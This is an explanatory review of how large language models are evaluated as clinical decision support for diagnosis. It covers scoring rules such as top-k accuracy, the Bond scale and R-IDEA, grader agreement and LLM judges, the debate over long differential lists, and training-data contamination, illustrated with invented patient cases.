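# Large language models for medical diagnosis: how they are evaluated and how they fail in clinical decision support

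## Diagnosis, differentials and what a language model is asked to add

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in free text. Given a patient's record and a question about it, an LLM can propose diagnoses, suggest further tests and give reasons for both. Health systems and software vendors are beginning to deploy LLMs for this work, according to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). When a clinician receives the answer and makes the decision, the LLM is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or suggestions about a particular patient.

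The case for such support rests on how often diagnosis goes wrong. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, report that 5 to 15 per cent of people seeking health care experience a wrong, late or missed diagnosis. LLMs do well on many written tests of diagnosis, but clinicians have reported recurrent faults in their answers: they repeat diagnoses the doctor has already confirmed, list many irrelevant possibilities, and fail to connect genetic or specialist findings to a disease. These count as faults because of how doctors diagnose and what they want from a list of possible diagnoses.

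### From complaint to diagnosis

A hypothetical 46-year-old man has been short of breath on stairs for two months. His record already lists two diagnoses, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. His doctor asks about the breathlessness and his medical history, examines him, orders tests and perhaps refers him to a colleague. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, describes this process as a cycle in which the doctor gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if the information does not yet explain the problem.

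A diagnosis usually starts as a list of diseases that could explain the patient's current problem, often ranked by likelihood. Doctors call this list the differential diagnosis, or differential. An experienced doctor sometimes needs no list because the signs are unmistakable, as with the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease. When the symptoms fit several diseases, the doctor works more slowly, asking what the history and examination should show if the patient had each disease and whether they do show it. This shortens the list. Once only one or two diseases remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one accounts for all the findings, whether it fits this patient's body and risks, and whether a single disease is enough to explain the findings.

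Diagnosis seldom ends in certainty. A doctor can start treatment once they are sure enough that its likely benefit outweighs its harm, taking into account the harm of waiting. The patient's response is then further but weak evidence about the diagnosis, because patients also recover without treatment and correct treatments sometimes fail.

### How a test result changes a probability

Tests shift probabilities, and the size of the shift depends on the starting point. Suppose the doctor wonders about a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and that 100 of every 1,000 men with this complaint and history have one. The prior probability is then 10 per cent. The doctor orders a blood test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which means that 90 of every 100 people with the disease test positive, and a specificity of 80 per cent, which means that 80 of every 100 people without it test negative.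 (All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

Of the 100 men with a clot, 90 test positive. Of the 900 without one, 180 also test positive. A positive result therefore places the patient among 270 men, of whom 90 have the disease, and his probability rises from 10 to 33 per cent. A negative result places him among 730 men, of whom 10 have it, and his probability falls to 1.4 per cent. Bayes' rule expresses the positive case in one line:

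posterior = (sensitivity × prior) ÷ [(sensitivity × prior) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

With the numbers filled in, that is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. Symptoms and signs work the same way as laboratory tests, since each is more common in people with some diseases than in people without them. Few doctors do this calculation at the bedside, but the logic guards against the common mistake of seeing the typical features of a rare disease and forgetting that it is rare.

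If the prior is instead 1 per cent, as it might be for a disease far down the list, the same positive result raises the probability to only about 4 per cent (9 true positives among 207 positive results). Nearly everyone who tests positive does not have the disease, and some of them will go on to scans, biopsies or treatment they did not need, a cascade the National Academies warn about. This is the main reason to worry about a program that adds many unlikely diseases to a list, because each addition may prompt another test.

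Pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery) do grave harm if treated late, so doctors investigate them even when suspicion is low. Likelihood alone is therefore a poor guide to which diseases matter. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a paper on the design of decision support, the most probable disease may have little effect on the patient's outcome, while missing a severe one may have a large effect.

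### What belongs on the list

This man's high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease are confirmed diagnoses, already in his record before anyone asked about his breathlessness. A new hypothesis is a disease that is not yet in the record and could explain the complaint, such as narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart. A complication is a new problem caused by a known disease or its treatment. Failing kidneys can cause anaemia and years of high blood pressure can weaken the heart, and either would leave him breathless. A cannot-miss diagnosis is one the doctor must consider even when it is unlikely, because missing it can kill or disable the patient. Both new hypotheses and complications can be cannot-miss diagnoses, since the label depends on the consequences of missing them.

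This doctor learns nothing from "chronic kidney disease", which is already confirmed, but can test and act on "fluid on the lungs because the kidney disease has worsened". *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, a study of recurring diagnostic errors, includes among them the habit of blaming new symptoms on an old disease. In its example, doctors attributed a patient's cough and weight loss to chronic lung disease, which delayed the diagnosis of lung cancer. Doctors may therefore benefit a good deal from a list that includes reasons to doubt an old diagnosis, or to think that it cannot explain the new symptom.

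Nobody can judge a list of diagnoses without knowing what its reader already knew. The entry "heart failure" may help a junior doctor who has just met the patient, but it adds nothing for the cardiologist who wrote the referral. Hautz and colleagues' trial protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, notes that misdiagnosis is most common when the doctor never considered the right disease, and that doctors without the right hypothesis tend to explain away evidence that does not fit. A reminder of the missing diagnosis can help in these cases. The trial excluded people with a worsening known condition and people whom another doctor had referred with a diagnosis. Those exclusions were meant to favour the software, but hospital wards have many such patients.

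### What the model receives and returns

Most tests of LLMs use vignettes, written cases prepared for teaching or testing in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. A vignette might give the patient's age, complaint, past illnesses, examination findings and a few telling test results. A real record contains notes by several people, copied passages, medication lists and many laboratory values, most of them normal, and nobody has marked what matters. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used both kinds of input. They caution that vignettes may overstate how well a model copes with messy data, because clinicians have already cleaned up the case. Their comparison covered only text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see how ill the patient looks and examine the scan itself.

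In genetic cases, the input may include phenotypes and variants. A phenotype is a patient's observable features, which specialists often code with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary. A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence, and it may or may not cause disease. A laboratory can report variants in a table that lists the gene, the exact change and a judgement on whether the change is harmful. Some studies omit this table. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* used prompts generated from coded case descriptions and gave the same descriptions, without DNA data, to Exomiser, an established program that ranks genetic diseases.

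The model usually answers with a ranked differential and a reason for each entry, and it often proposes the next test. The length of the differential depends largely on the request. In their emergency department experiment, Brodeur and colleagues capped every differential at five diagnoses for both doctors and models. Because an LLM composes its answer as text, the ranking may not come from a calculation like the one above, and a percentage beside a disease may only be a plausible figure.

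Clinicians can use such a program in several ways. It can give a second opinion on a case that a doctor is also assessing. Brodeur and colleagues tested this use with real emergency records as they stood at triage, at the first doctor's evaluation and at admission to a ward or intensive care. It can also list possible diagnoses early, before the doctor has settled on a plan. Swiss emergency doctors used older software, Isabel Pro, this way in the trial by Hautz and colleagues. They took the history, examined the patient, typed in the signs and symptoms they thought relevant, and read the suggestions before deciding on further tests.

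A language model can check a clinician's work in the background, without the clinician asking it to. AI Consult, an LLM-based tool in Kenyan primary care clinics, analyses what the clinician enters in the record and flags possible concerns in green, yellow or red, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. It also suggests diagnoses and treatments in line with national guidelines, and the clinician is free to ignore its suggestions.

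These uses differ in whether the model is given the doctor's own thinking. A background check needs the doctor's plan because that is what it checks. A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, and showing the model the doctor's differential can undermine that independence. The model may then repeat the doctor's diagnoses or proposed tests as though they came from its own analysis, which Lopez and colleagues call content steering. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is relying partly on their own opinion.

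### Before language models

In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in the journal *Science* that machines be tested on difficult cases, and Brodeur and colleagues credit them with the standard that the field still uses. In a companion paper that year, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, they wrote that much work remained to try such methods under practical conditions. Later programs included MYCIN, which advised on infections, and INTERNIST-1, which covered all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) evaluated the latter on 19 case exercises from Massachusetts General Hospital. LLMs are still often tested on cases from the same published series, in which an expert reasons through a hard case before learning the answer.

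Differential diagnosis generators are programs that turn a patient's data into a list of candidate diseases, and the length of these lists was an early problem. Berner and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, tested four programs on 105 difficult cases. The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, but on average only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses they listed were relevant. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of, which helps a reader who can pick them out. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles and found that lists averaged 40 to 49 diagnoses for two of the older programs, Meditel and QMR, and 13 and 30 in two studies of the newer Isabel. As they point out,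 a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer but less likely to be useful to a busy doctor, who may overlook it.

The older programs also burdened users with data entry. Each case had to be translated into the developer's vocabulary, and in one study that Riches and colleagues cite, a QMR consultation took up to 240 minutes. LLMs read ordinary notes, which removes most of that work but also removes the doctor's selection of what to include. A doctor typing symptoms into an older program leaves out what needs no explaining, whereas a model given the whole record receives the old diagnoses along with the new complaint, often with no indication of which one the doctor is asking about.

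### Three faults in one answer

Suppose the breathless man's doctor gives an LLM his full record. It contains clinic notes, a heart scan showing a thickened wall, a mention of burning pain in his hands and feet since boyhood, an eye clinic's letter describing whorl-shaped deposits in both corneas, and a table of genetic variants, including one in the GLA gene. The model returns twenty possible diagnoses.

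The model's top five diagnoses include high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, both already confirmed. This is redundant listing, in which a model presents a confirmed diagnosis as a new hypothesis. Both entries are correct, and high blood pressure may have contributed to the thickened heart, but the doctor asked what else might be wrong, and these entries take up two of the places the doctor is most likely to read.

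Asthma, an overactive thyroid, altitude sickness and a dozen other possible causes of breathlessness appear further down the list. This man's breathing tests and thyroid results are normal and he lives at sea level, so his record already contains evidence against them. An entry is irrelevant, not just improbable, when the facts of the case give no good reason to pursue it. Pulmonary embolism is also improbable here, but it belongs on the list until the doctor has excluded it.

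Fabry disease is missing from the list, although every clue was in the input. In this inherited disorder, changes in the GLA gene leave the body short of an enzyme, so a fatty substance builds up in the kidneys, heart, nerves and corneas. It would account for the scan, the pain, the eye findings and probably the kidney disease that the record presents as settled. The variant alone does not prove the diagnosis, since many variants are harmless, but measuring the enzyme in his blood would largely settle the question. The model may even have mentioned the variant or suggested "inherited heart disease" without naming the disease that connects the findings. A test that checked only whether Fabry disease was among the twenty diagnoses would catch this omission, but the repeated diagnoses and padding would not affect the model's score.

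## How diagnostic answers are scored

A model's accuracy figure depends heavily on the rule used to score its list of possible diagnoses. When Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 published cases, the correct diagnosis came first in 52 per cent of its lists and appeared somewhere in 78.3 per cent. Also counting lists with a diagnosis that was very close or potentially helpful raised the figure to 97.9 per cent.

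### Looking for the right disease on the list

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the model's list. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first entry, while top-10 accuracy gives a correct diagnosis in tenth place the same credit as one in first. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, reanalysed ten-item lists that three older models had produced for 392 case reports, and counted 823 correct entries and 10,875 incorrect ones. Most of that imbalance is unavoidable, because a case with one final diagnosis leaves about nine places for wrong ones, but top-10 accuracy is the same whether those wrong diagnoses were sensible or not.

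Hirosawa and colleagues point out that even a correct diagnosis may have little support in the case description. They tried to measure that support with a second, small language model, which calculated how predictable each disease's name was after the text of the case. In about two-thirds of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, the correct one scored better. However, the method did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the strongest wrong one, and a common disease name may be easy to predict after almost any case.

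The Bond scale gives partial credit for near misses. Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, used the original to compare four older programs on 20 test cases. LLM researchers use an adapted version, which Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, set out level by level:

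| Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close to the actual diagnosis |

The scale has no score of 1. In one case, the final diagnosis was neurosyphilis (syphilis of the nervous system). GPT-4 listed twelve diseases, with "syphilis" tenth, and scored 5. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, listed ten diseases without syphilis and scored 2. A list containing only neurosyphilis would also have scored 5, so the scale does not distinguish a confident correct answer from a lucky guess in tenth place.

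Some studies count only a Bond score of 5 as correct, some also accept a 4, and others report the average, which can hide differences in how often models include the exact diagnosis. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) reports an average score of 4.2 for both models, although DeepSeek-R1 included the exact diagnosis in 48 per cent of its cases and GPT-4 in 64 per cent of a partly different set. DeepSeek-R1 had the lower rate despite writing longer lists, which averaged 11.9 entries against 9.0 for GPT-4.

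### One patient, two lists

An invented case shows how much the measures can differ. A 68-year-old woman who already has diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease comes to hospital with back pain, anaemia and rapidly worsening kidney function. She is diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Her discharge record contains four codes, one for each disease.

List A has three new hypotheses: cancer that has spread to the spine, myeloma, and a spinal infection. List B has ten entries. It starts with her diabetes, hypertension and kidney disease, continues with six diseases that nothing in her record suggests, and ends with myeloma.

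Recall is the share of correct diagnoses that the model lists, and precision is the share of listed diagnoses that are correct. Both depend on which diagnoses the grader puts in the answer key.

| Measure | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Bond scale | 5 | 5 |
| Top-10 accuracy | correct | correct |
| Top-3 accuracy | correct | incorrect |
| Recall, four discharge codes | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
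| Precision, four discharge codes | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Precision, new disease only | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Redundant items | 0 | 3 |

List B scores higher on both recall and precision when graded against the discharge codes, because three of its four correct entries are diseases the doctor already knew about. The ranking reverses when the grader removes the confirmed diagnoses from the answer key. List B's precision then drops to 10 per cent, and three of its ten entries are counted separately as redundant. Discharge codes are convenient for researchers because hospitals already record them, but they cover all the patient's conditions without marking which one the doctor was trying to diagnose.

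Precision is also flawed, because it penalises a list for including reasonable alternatives. When only one disease is right, a list that contains it has a precision of one divided by the list's length. List A would therefore have scored 100 per cent without its two other hypotheses, even though both deserved investigation in a woman with back pain and anaemia. A model optimised only for high precision would name just one disease.

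Some studies have therefore asked doctors to judge the list as a whole. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, an evaluation of software from the company Babylon, combined precision and recall with a four-point rating by three doctors, who could rate a list "poor" for omitting the most important conditions or for including completely unrelated ones. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, applied a similar penalty when scoring the main diagnosis. A correct answer earned 2 points, but one correct major diagnosis among several wrong ones earned only 1. Either rule could lower List B's score for padding, but a doctor would still have to decide how to treat its three redundant entries.

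### Checklists and marks for reasoning

For questions about what to do next, graders often use an additive checklist. Experts list the items a good answer should contain, each worth about a point, and the grader adds up the points for the items that appear. Brodeur and colleagues used such checklists for the Grey Matters cases, five vignettes about managing patients. Recommending an extra test usually loses no points, so a longer answer can gain points with little risk of losing any.

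Limiting the number of diagnoses a model can give reduces the advantage of listing many. For another set of vignettes, the Landmark cases, the model had to give three diagnoses, findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and three next steps. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, describes a checklist with up to two points each for the supporting findings, the opposing findings and every next step. A model cannot gain extra points by naming twenty diseases, but it can still earn many points with the wrong final diagnosis.

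The Revised-IDEA score, or R-IDEA, applies to written reasoning. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, designed it to give trainee doctors feedback on their admission notes. It has four parts and a maximum of 10 points:

- Up to 4 points for a summary of the patient, one each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms such as "volume overload".
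- Up to 2 for the differential, with full marks if the writer states it and ranks it explicitly.
- Up to 2 for explaining the leading diagnosis, with full marks for two or more objective findings.
- Up to 2 for explaining at least one alternative in the same way.

A total of 6 or more out of 10 counts as high quality, and 53 per cent of the 252 trainee notes reached it. The doctors who developed the score did not have the full patient charts, so they rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. A well-argued case for the wrong disease can therefore score 10. Trainees did worst at explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2, and Schaye and colleagues suspect they spent less time on it. Language models readily write such explanations. In Brodeur and colleagues' test, o1-preview scored 10 on 78 of 80 responses, so the scale can barely distinguish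 it from a better model.

### Matching answers to disease codes

Deciding whether a free-text answer names the right disease takes medical knowledge and sometimes a fair amount of judgement. In one published case of a heart attack linked to pregnancy, GPT-4 suggested "heart failure secondary to severe pre-eclampsia", which is incorrect but is also a heart complication around childbirth. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* cites this case as a reason to replace human graders with a fixed rule.

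The rule relies on Mondo, a catalogue that gives each disease an identifier and places it under broader groups. Software first looks for a Mondo name or synonym that exactly matches the model's words. If it finds none, it takes the most similar term above a set threshold. The software matched 94 per cent of the models' answers to Mondo terms in this way. An answer counts as correct if it has the same identifier as the true diagnosis, an equivalent one, or that of a slightly broader group. For example, "geleophysic dysplasia" is accepted for geleophysic dysplasia 2, one of its genetic subtypes. This is fair when the model has no DNA data, but it would be too generous in a test of whether the model can link a particular gene to its disease.

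Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, use the tree structure of ICD-10, the international coding system for diseases, to give partial credit. The tree has four levels: chapter, section, category and subcategory. The program adds every broader level to each diagnosis, both in the model's list and in the reference list, and then compares the two expanded sets:

precision = shared codes ÷ codes in the model's expanded set

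recall = shared codes ÷ codes in the reference set after expansion

If the reference diagnosis is influenza (J11.1) and the model answers pneumonia (J18.9), the answer gets partial credit. The influenza set contains J11.1, its category J11, the section for influenza and pneumonia, and the chapter on respiratory disease. The pneumonia set contains J18.9, its category J18, and the same section and chapter. Two of the four codes in each set match, so precision and recall are both 50 per cent. An answer of migraine would share no codes and score zero. Lim and colleagues average each measure over all cases and combine the averages into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

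This changed the order of the 22 models tested on 730 synthetic cases. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 20th place on top-5 accuracy to 2nd, though second and tenth place were only about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The coding was reliable, with a correct ICD-10 match for 93.1 per cent of 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand. But diagnoses that are close in ICD-10 can differ in how dangerous they are. A heart attack and stable angina share a section, although only the heart attack is an emergency. A program could also use the codes to count redundant entries by comparing each one with the diagnoses already in the record, but neither of these scoring rules includes that step.

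### When graders disagree

Human graders differ even on the Bond scale. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues report that two doctors gave the same score to 46 of 70 lists from GPT-4, or 66 per cent, and to 78 per cent of the lists in their own study. Researchers usually settle the differences by discussion. They also report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

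A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each mark.

Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as right or wrong. They both call 88 right and 2 wrong, and they disagree on the other ten, five in each direction, so they agree on 90 per cent. Each grader calls 93 answers right, so by chance they would agree on (0.93 × 0.93) + (0.07 × 0.07), or 87 per cent. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is 0.03 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.23. If they had both called 45 answers right and 45 wrong, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.80.

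Kappa was low in the first example because the graders hardly agreed on which answers were bad. The first grader marked seven answers wrong, and the second agreed on only two of them. Most of the 90 per cent agreement came from good answers that were easy to grade. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern when two doctors scored o1-preview's test plans. The doctors agreed on 87 per cent of plans, but kappa was only 0.26, which they attribute to severe imbalance between the marks. So few plans were poor that the study gives little evidence of whether the doctors would have agreed on one, and the low kappa does not show that they graded carelessly.

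When graders score answers on a scale with several levels, researchers often measure their agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5. *ASCENT* (2026), a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared two language models as graders on 313 diagnoses. The models agreed on 84 per cent, and the same judgements gave a kappa of 0.62 without weights, 0.70 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights, which penalise large disagreements most heavily. Because the weighting changes the result, a kappa reported without it is hard to compare with others.

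### Language models as graders

Doctors' time is expensive, so many researchers now use LLM-as-judge, in which one language model grades the answers of another. In the simplest form, the judge receives the true diagnosis and the model's answer and replies yes or no. Hirosawa (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, compared GPT-4 in this role with physicians on 1,176 lists:

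| | GPT-4: diagnosis present | GPT-4: diagnosis absent |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: present | 636 | 189 |
| Physicians: absent | 21 | 330 |

GPT-4 agreed with the physicians on 966 lists, or 82.1 per cent. Chance agreement was 52.4 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.63. The two physicians agreed with each other on 88.8 per cent, with a kappa of 0.75. GPT-4 rejected 189 diagnoses that the physicians had accepted and accepted 21 that they had rejected, so its scores would have understated the accuracy of the models under test.

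Other judges are too lenient, which inflates accuracy figures. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of how models revise their diagnoses, GPT-5-mini rarely missed a valid match, but two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7 per cent of the matches it had accepted. Its kappa of 0.72 was still higher than that of Hirosawa's judge, because kappa measures how much raters disagree, not whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

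How often LLM judges agree with experts also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83 per cent across 13 studies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning about diagnosis and safety. On the complex tasks, physicians agreed with each other only slightly more than the LLM judges agreed with them.

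In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues had three leading models score responses using the published rules from several clinical studies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest of the three on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 71 per cent compared with 88 from physicians, but it was the most lenient on emergency cases. On the Landmark cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68 per cent of responses, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 30 per cent or less. Comparing two studies that used different judges is therefore risky, even if both used the same scoring rules.

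The same team trained a smaller model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with the physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. A model trained this way also learns any leniency in the physicians' scoring.

A panel of doctors is not always a better scorer than a jury of language models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared such a jury with a second panel of doctors who rescored 30 cases. For the quality of the differential diagnosis, the jury's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the original expert panel's scores, while the second panel's had a correlation of only 0.11. This is good evidence that a jury can reproduce a particular panel's judgments, but weaker evidence that those judgments are correct.

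*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that earlier research on general chatbots found LLM judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output, although another study found no preference for length. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their medical tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A judge that reliably finds myeloma on a list may still be poor at recognising which other entries are redundant.

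### The dispute over long answers

Brodeur and colleagues' most-quoted result comes from the Grey Matters checklists, on which the median scores were 89 per cent for o1-preview and 34 per cent for doctors with conventional resources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (Allen Li, 2026), an eLetter responding to their *Science* paper, argues that the scoring favoured long answers over focused ones.

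Li's first example is the Bond scale. The model was told that its differential could be any length, and a correct diagnosis anywhere on it earned full credit. On 101 cases, o1-preview had a top-1 accuracy of 66.3 per cent and a top-10 accuracy of 81.2 per cent. Li attributes the 15-point gap to enumeration, the gain from listing more diseases. The second example is a checklist question about unexplained weight loss, which offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. Li notes an exception in a question on antibiotics, which explicitly gave zero for clinically wrong choices, but it deducted no points either.

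In the third example, the patient had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations. The graders gave the plan 1 out of 2, or "helpful". The preprint defines a 1 as a plan that would have helped or would have reached the diagnosis by a different test, and this plan included several reasonable bowel investigations. The scale did not let graders deduct points for the other tests.

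Li's objection that the scoring rules favour long answers is sound, but it explains only part of the results. Top-10 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy, but o1-preview also beat the physician baseline on top-1, where a long list gives no advantage. Long answers could also score badly. A plan of twenty tests for another patient scored 0 because it omitted the blood ammonia test that mattered. GPT-4's median score on the Grey Matters checklists was only 42 per cent, so being a language model was not enough to score highly, although o1-preview may have written more than GPT-4. In the emergency department experiment, answers were limited to five diagnoses, so long lists were impossible. The 55-point gap on Grey Matters is the result most open to Li's objection.

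There is also a good argument for listing more diagnoses. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* describes a broader differential as a recognised guard against diagnostic error, since emergency doctors cannot recall every disease that might fit. An extra entry is worth adding if p × H is greater than c, where p is the probability that the patient has the disease and the doctor would otherwise miss it, H is the harm of missing it, and c is the burden of considering it. If missing the disease is 1,000 times as bad as reading one more line, the entry is worth adding when p is above 0.1 per cent. If the entry is likely to lead to a scan or biopsy, c is much larger, so p must be much higher too.

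This argument may justify some unlikely entries on List B, especially cannot-miss diagnoses, but not repeating her diabetes, hypertension and kidney disease, which the doctor already has in the record. A fair score would treat these two kinds of extra entry differently, but the Bond scale does not account for either.

Brodeur and colleagues concede several of these limits. The preprint described "superhuman" performance in every experiment, but the published paper's abstract and conclusions omit the word. The published version adds that o1-preview did not show robust gains over earlier models on cannot-miss diagnoses or the Landmark cases, and that hospitals should monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. A 2026 paper by Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, goes further and suggests that existing scoring rules may reward good guesses.

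One test gave GPT-5 no more than about the first 40 words of each of 50 cases, from presentations that typically run to about 1,080 words. Forty words might give little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The correct diagnosis was in the model's top ten for 42 per cent of cases, in its top three for 14 per cent, and first for 12 per cent. Most of the successes therefore depended on allowing more than three guesses.

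### Cases the model has already seen

Language models train on enormous amounts of text, which may include published cases and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that recalls the answer to a case can score well without being able to diagnose a new patient, and no scoring rule can distinguish recall from diagnosis using the answer alone.

To check whether a model's score depends on having seen the cases in training, researchers usually compare cases published before and after the end of its training data. o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of the earlier cases and 73.5 per cent of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only about 34 later cases, a number inferred from the percentages, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on 70 older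 cases and 22 published after its training, and its lists included the correct diagnosis in 70 per cent of the older cases and 73 per cent of the newer ones. This result makes a large effect less likely, but the newer group is again small, and its cases may happen to be easier or harder.

Chan and colleagues rule out contamination on weaker evidence. They rely partly on DeepSeek-R1's description of its training data as ending in July 2024 and excluding subscription journals. Such descriptions are unreliable, and most of the study's cases appeared before that date. They also switched off internet search, but the model could still reproduce answers from its training data.

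Models are less likely to have seen unpublished cases in training. The Landmark cases have been kept out of public view for this reason, although Brodeur and colleagues had only six of them. For the forty-word experiment, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues used journal cases from 2025 onwards, after GPT-5's training data ended, so its guesses are unlikely to have come from memory. Recent cases only work for a while, because developers may train the next model on them.

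## Tests on written cases

In April 2026, two teams published apparently opposite findings about language models and diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues reported that a model had outperformed doctors in all of their experiments. Rao, Esmail and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reported failure rates that often exceeded 80 per cent on questions about differential diagnosis. Both teams used written cases, but they differed in how much of the case they gave the model before it answered and in what they accepted as a correct answer. These differences explain much of the disagreement.

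### The whole case at once

The largest set of cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study came from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which developers of diagnostic software have used since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues included all 143 cases published between 2021 and September 2024 that had a section on the differential diagnosis. For each case, they asked o1-preview for a differential and then asked which tests it would order next. Its differential contained the correct diagnosis in 78.3 per cent of cases.

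No doctors worked through all 143 cases. For 70 of them, the study compared o1-preview with GPT-4, which an earlier study had tested on the same cases. o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 62 of the 70 cases (88.6 per cent), and GPT-4 did so in 51 (72.9 per cent). The two performed identically on 48 cases, and GPT-4 did better on five.

o1-preview chose the right test in 87.5 per cent of 136 cases, and its plan would have been unhelpful in only 1.5 per cent. Its plans were judged against the tests that the patients' own doctors had done, and by the point of choosing a test, the case descriptions already contained most of what those doctors had learned.

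A second set of 20 cases came from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme of simulated patient encounters. Each case has four stages (triage, questions about symptoms, physical examination and test results), and the model wrote an assessment after each. It earned a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of the 80 assessments. Attending physicians, who are fully qualified, had earned a perfect score on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still training, on 16 of 72.

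Although o1-preview explained its reasoning far more fully than doctors did, it was not clearly better at naming cannot-miss diagnoses, the diseases that might kill the patient. Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of these appeared in the differential at triage, using lists that three internists had checked for an earlier study. o1-preview included a median of 92 per cent, not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. In the quarter of cases where it did worst, it left out more than a third. The comparison rests on 18 cases, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

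In five more cases, the models estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The study compared their estimates with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with reference answers that an expert panel had derived from the medical literature. The clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than the models' did. Overall, o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4, but it was much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the probability of heart disease after a test.

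### Doctors scored in earlier studies

The most striking comparisons with doctors, on the Grey Matters management vignettes and the unpublished Landmark diagnostic vignettes, rest on very few cases.

| | Grey Matters | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 5 | 6 |
| o1-preview, median score | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4, median score | 42% | 92% |
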